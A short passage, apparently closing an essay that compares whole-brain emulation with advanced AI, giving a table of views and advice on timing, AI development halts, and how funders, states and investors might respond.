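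| LessWrong post: emulation will come too late | Make small grants at most, and reconsider if AI development halts | Consider emulation only as part of a halt that could last more than a year | Prepare for AI |
| Hanson: emulations will find work whenever they come | Study how humans and emulations could share institutions | Prepare laws for a sudden change | Own assets that don't depend on wages |

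On present evidence, the timing argument is the most persuasive because it holds whether or not emulations would be trustworthy. No funder can make emulation arrive before advanced AI by paying for brain research alone. Other people would also have to stop building more advanced AI. A state has far more influence over that than a foundation does, but it would first have to negotiate a halt with its rivals.

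A selfish investor can ignore the dispute and buy shares in a company that sells brain-inspired AI. Most individuals can't affect whether emulation or advanced AI comes first, and the order makes little difference to how they should protect their savings, since wages could fall and computer makers could gain in both cases. The order matters more to people who hope to found large families of copies. If AI already does the work more cheaply, their copies may have no wages to live on, and the main remaining reason to be scanned is to survive.
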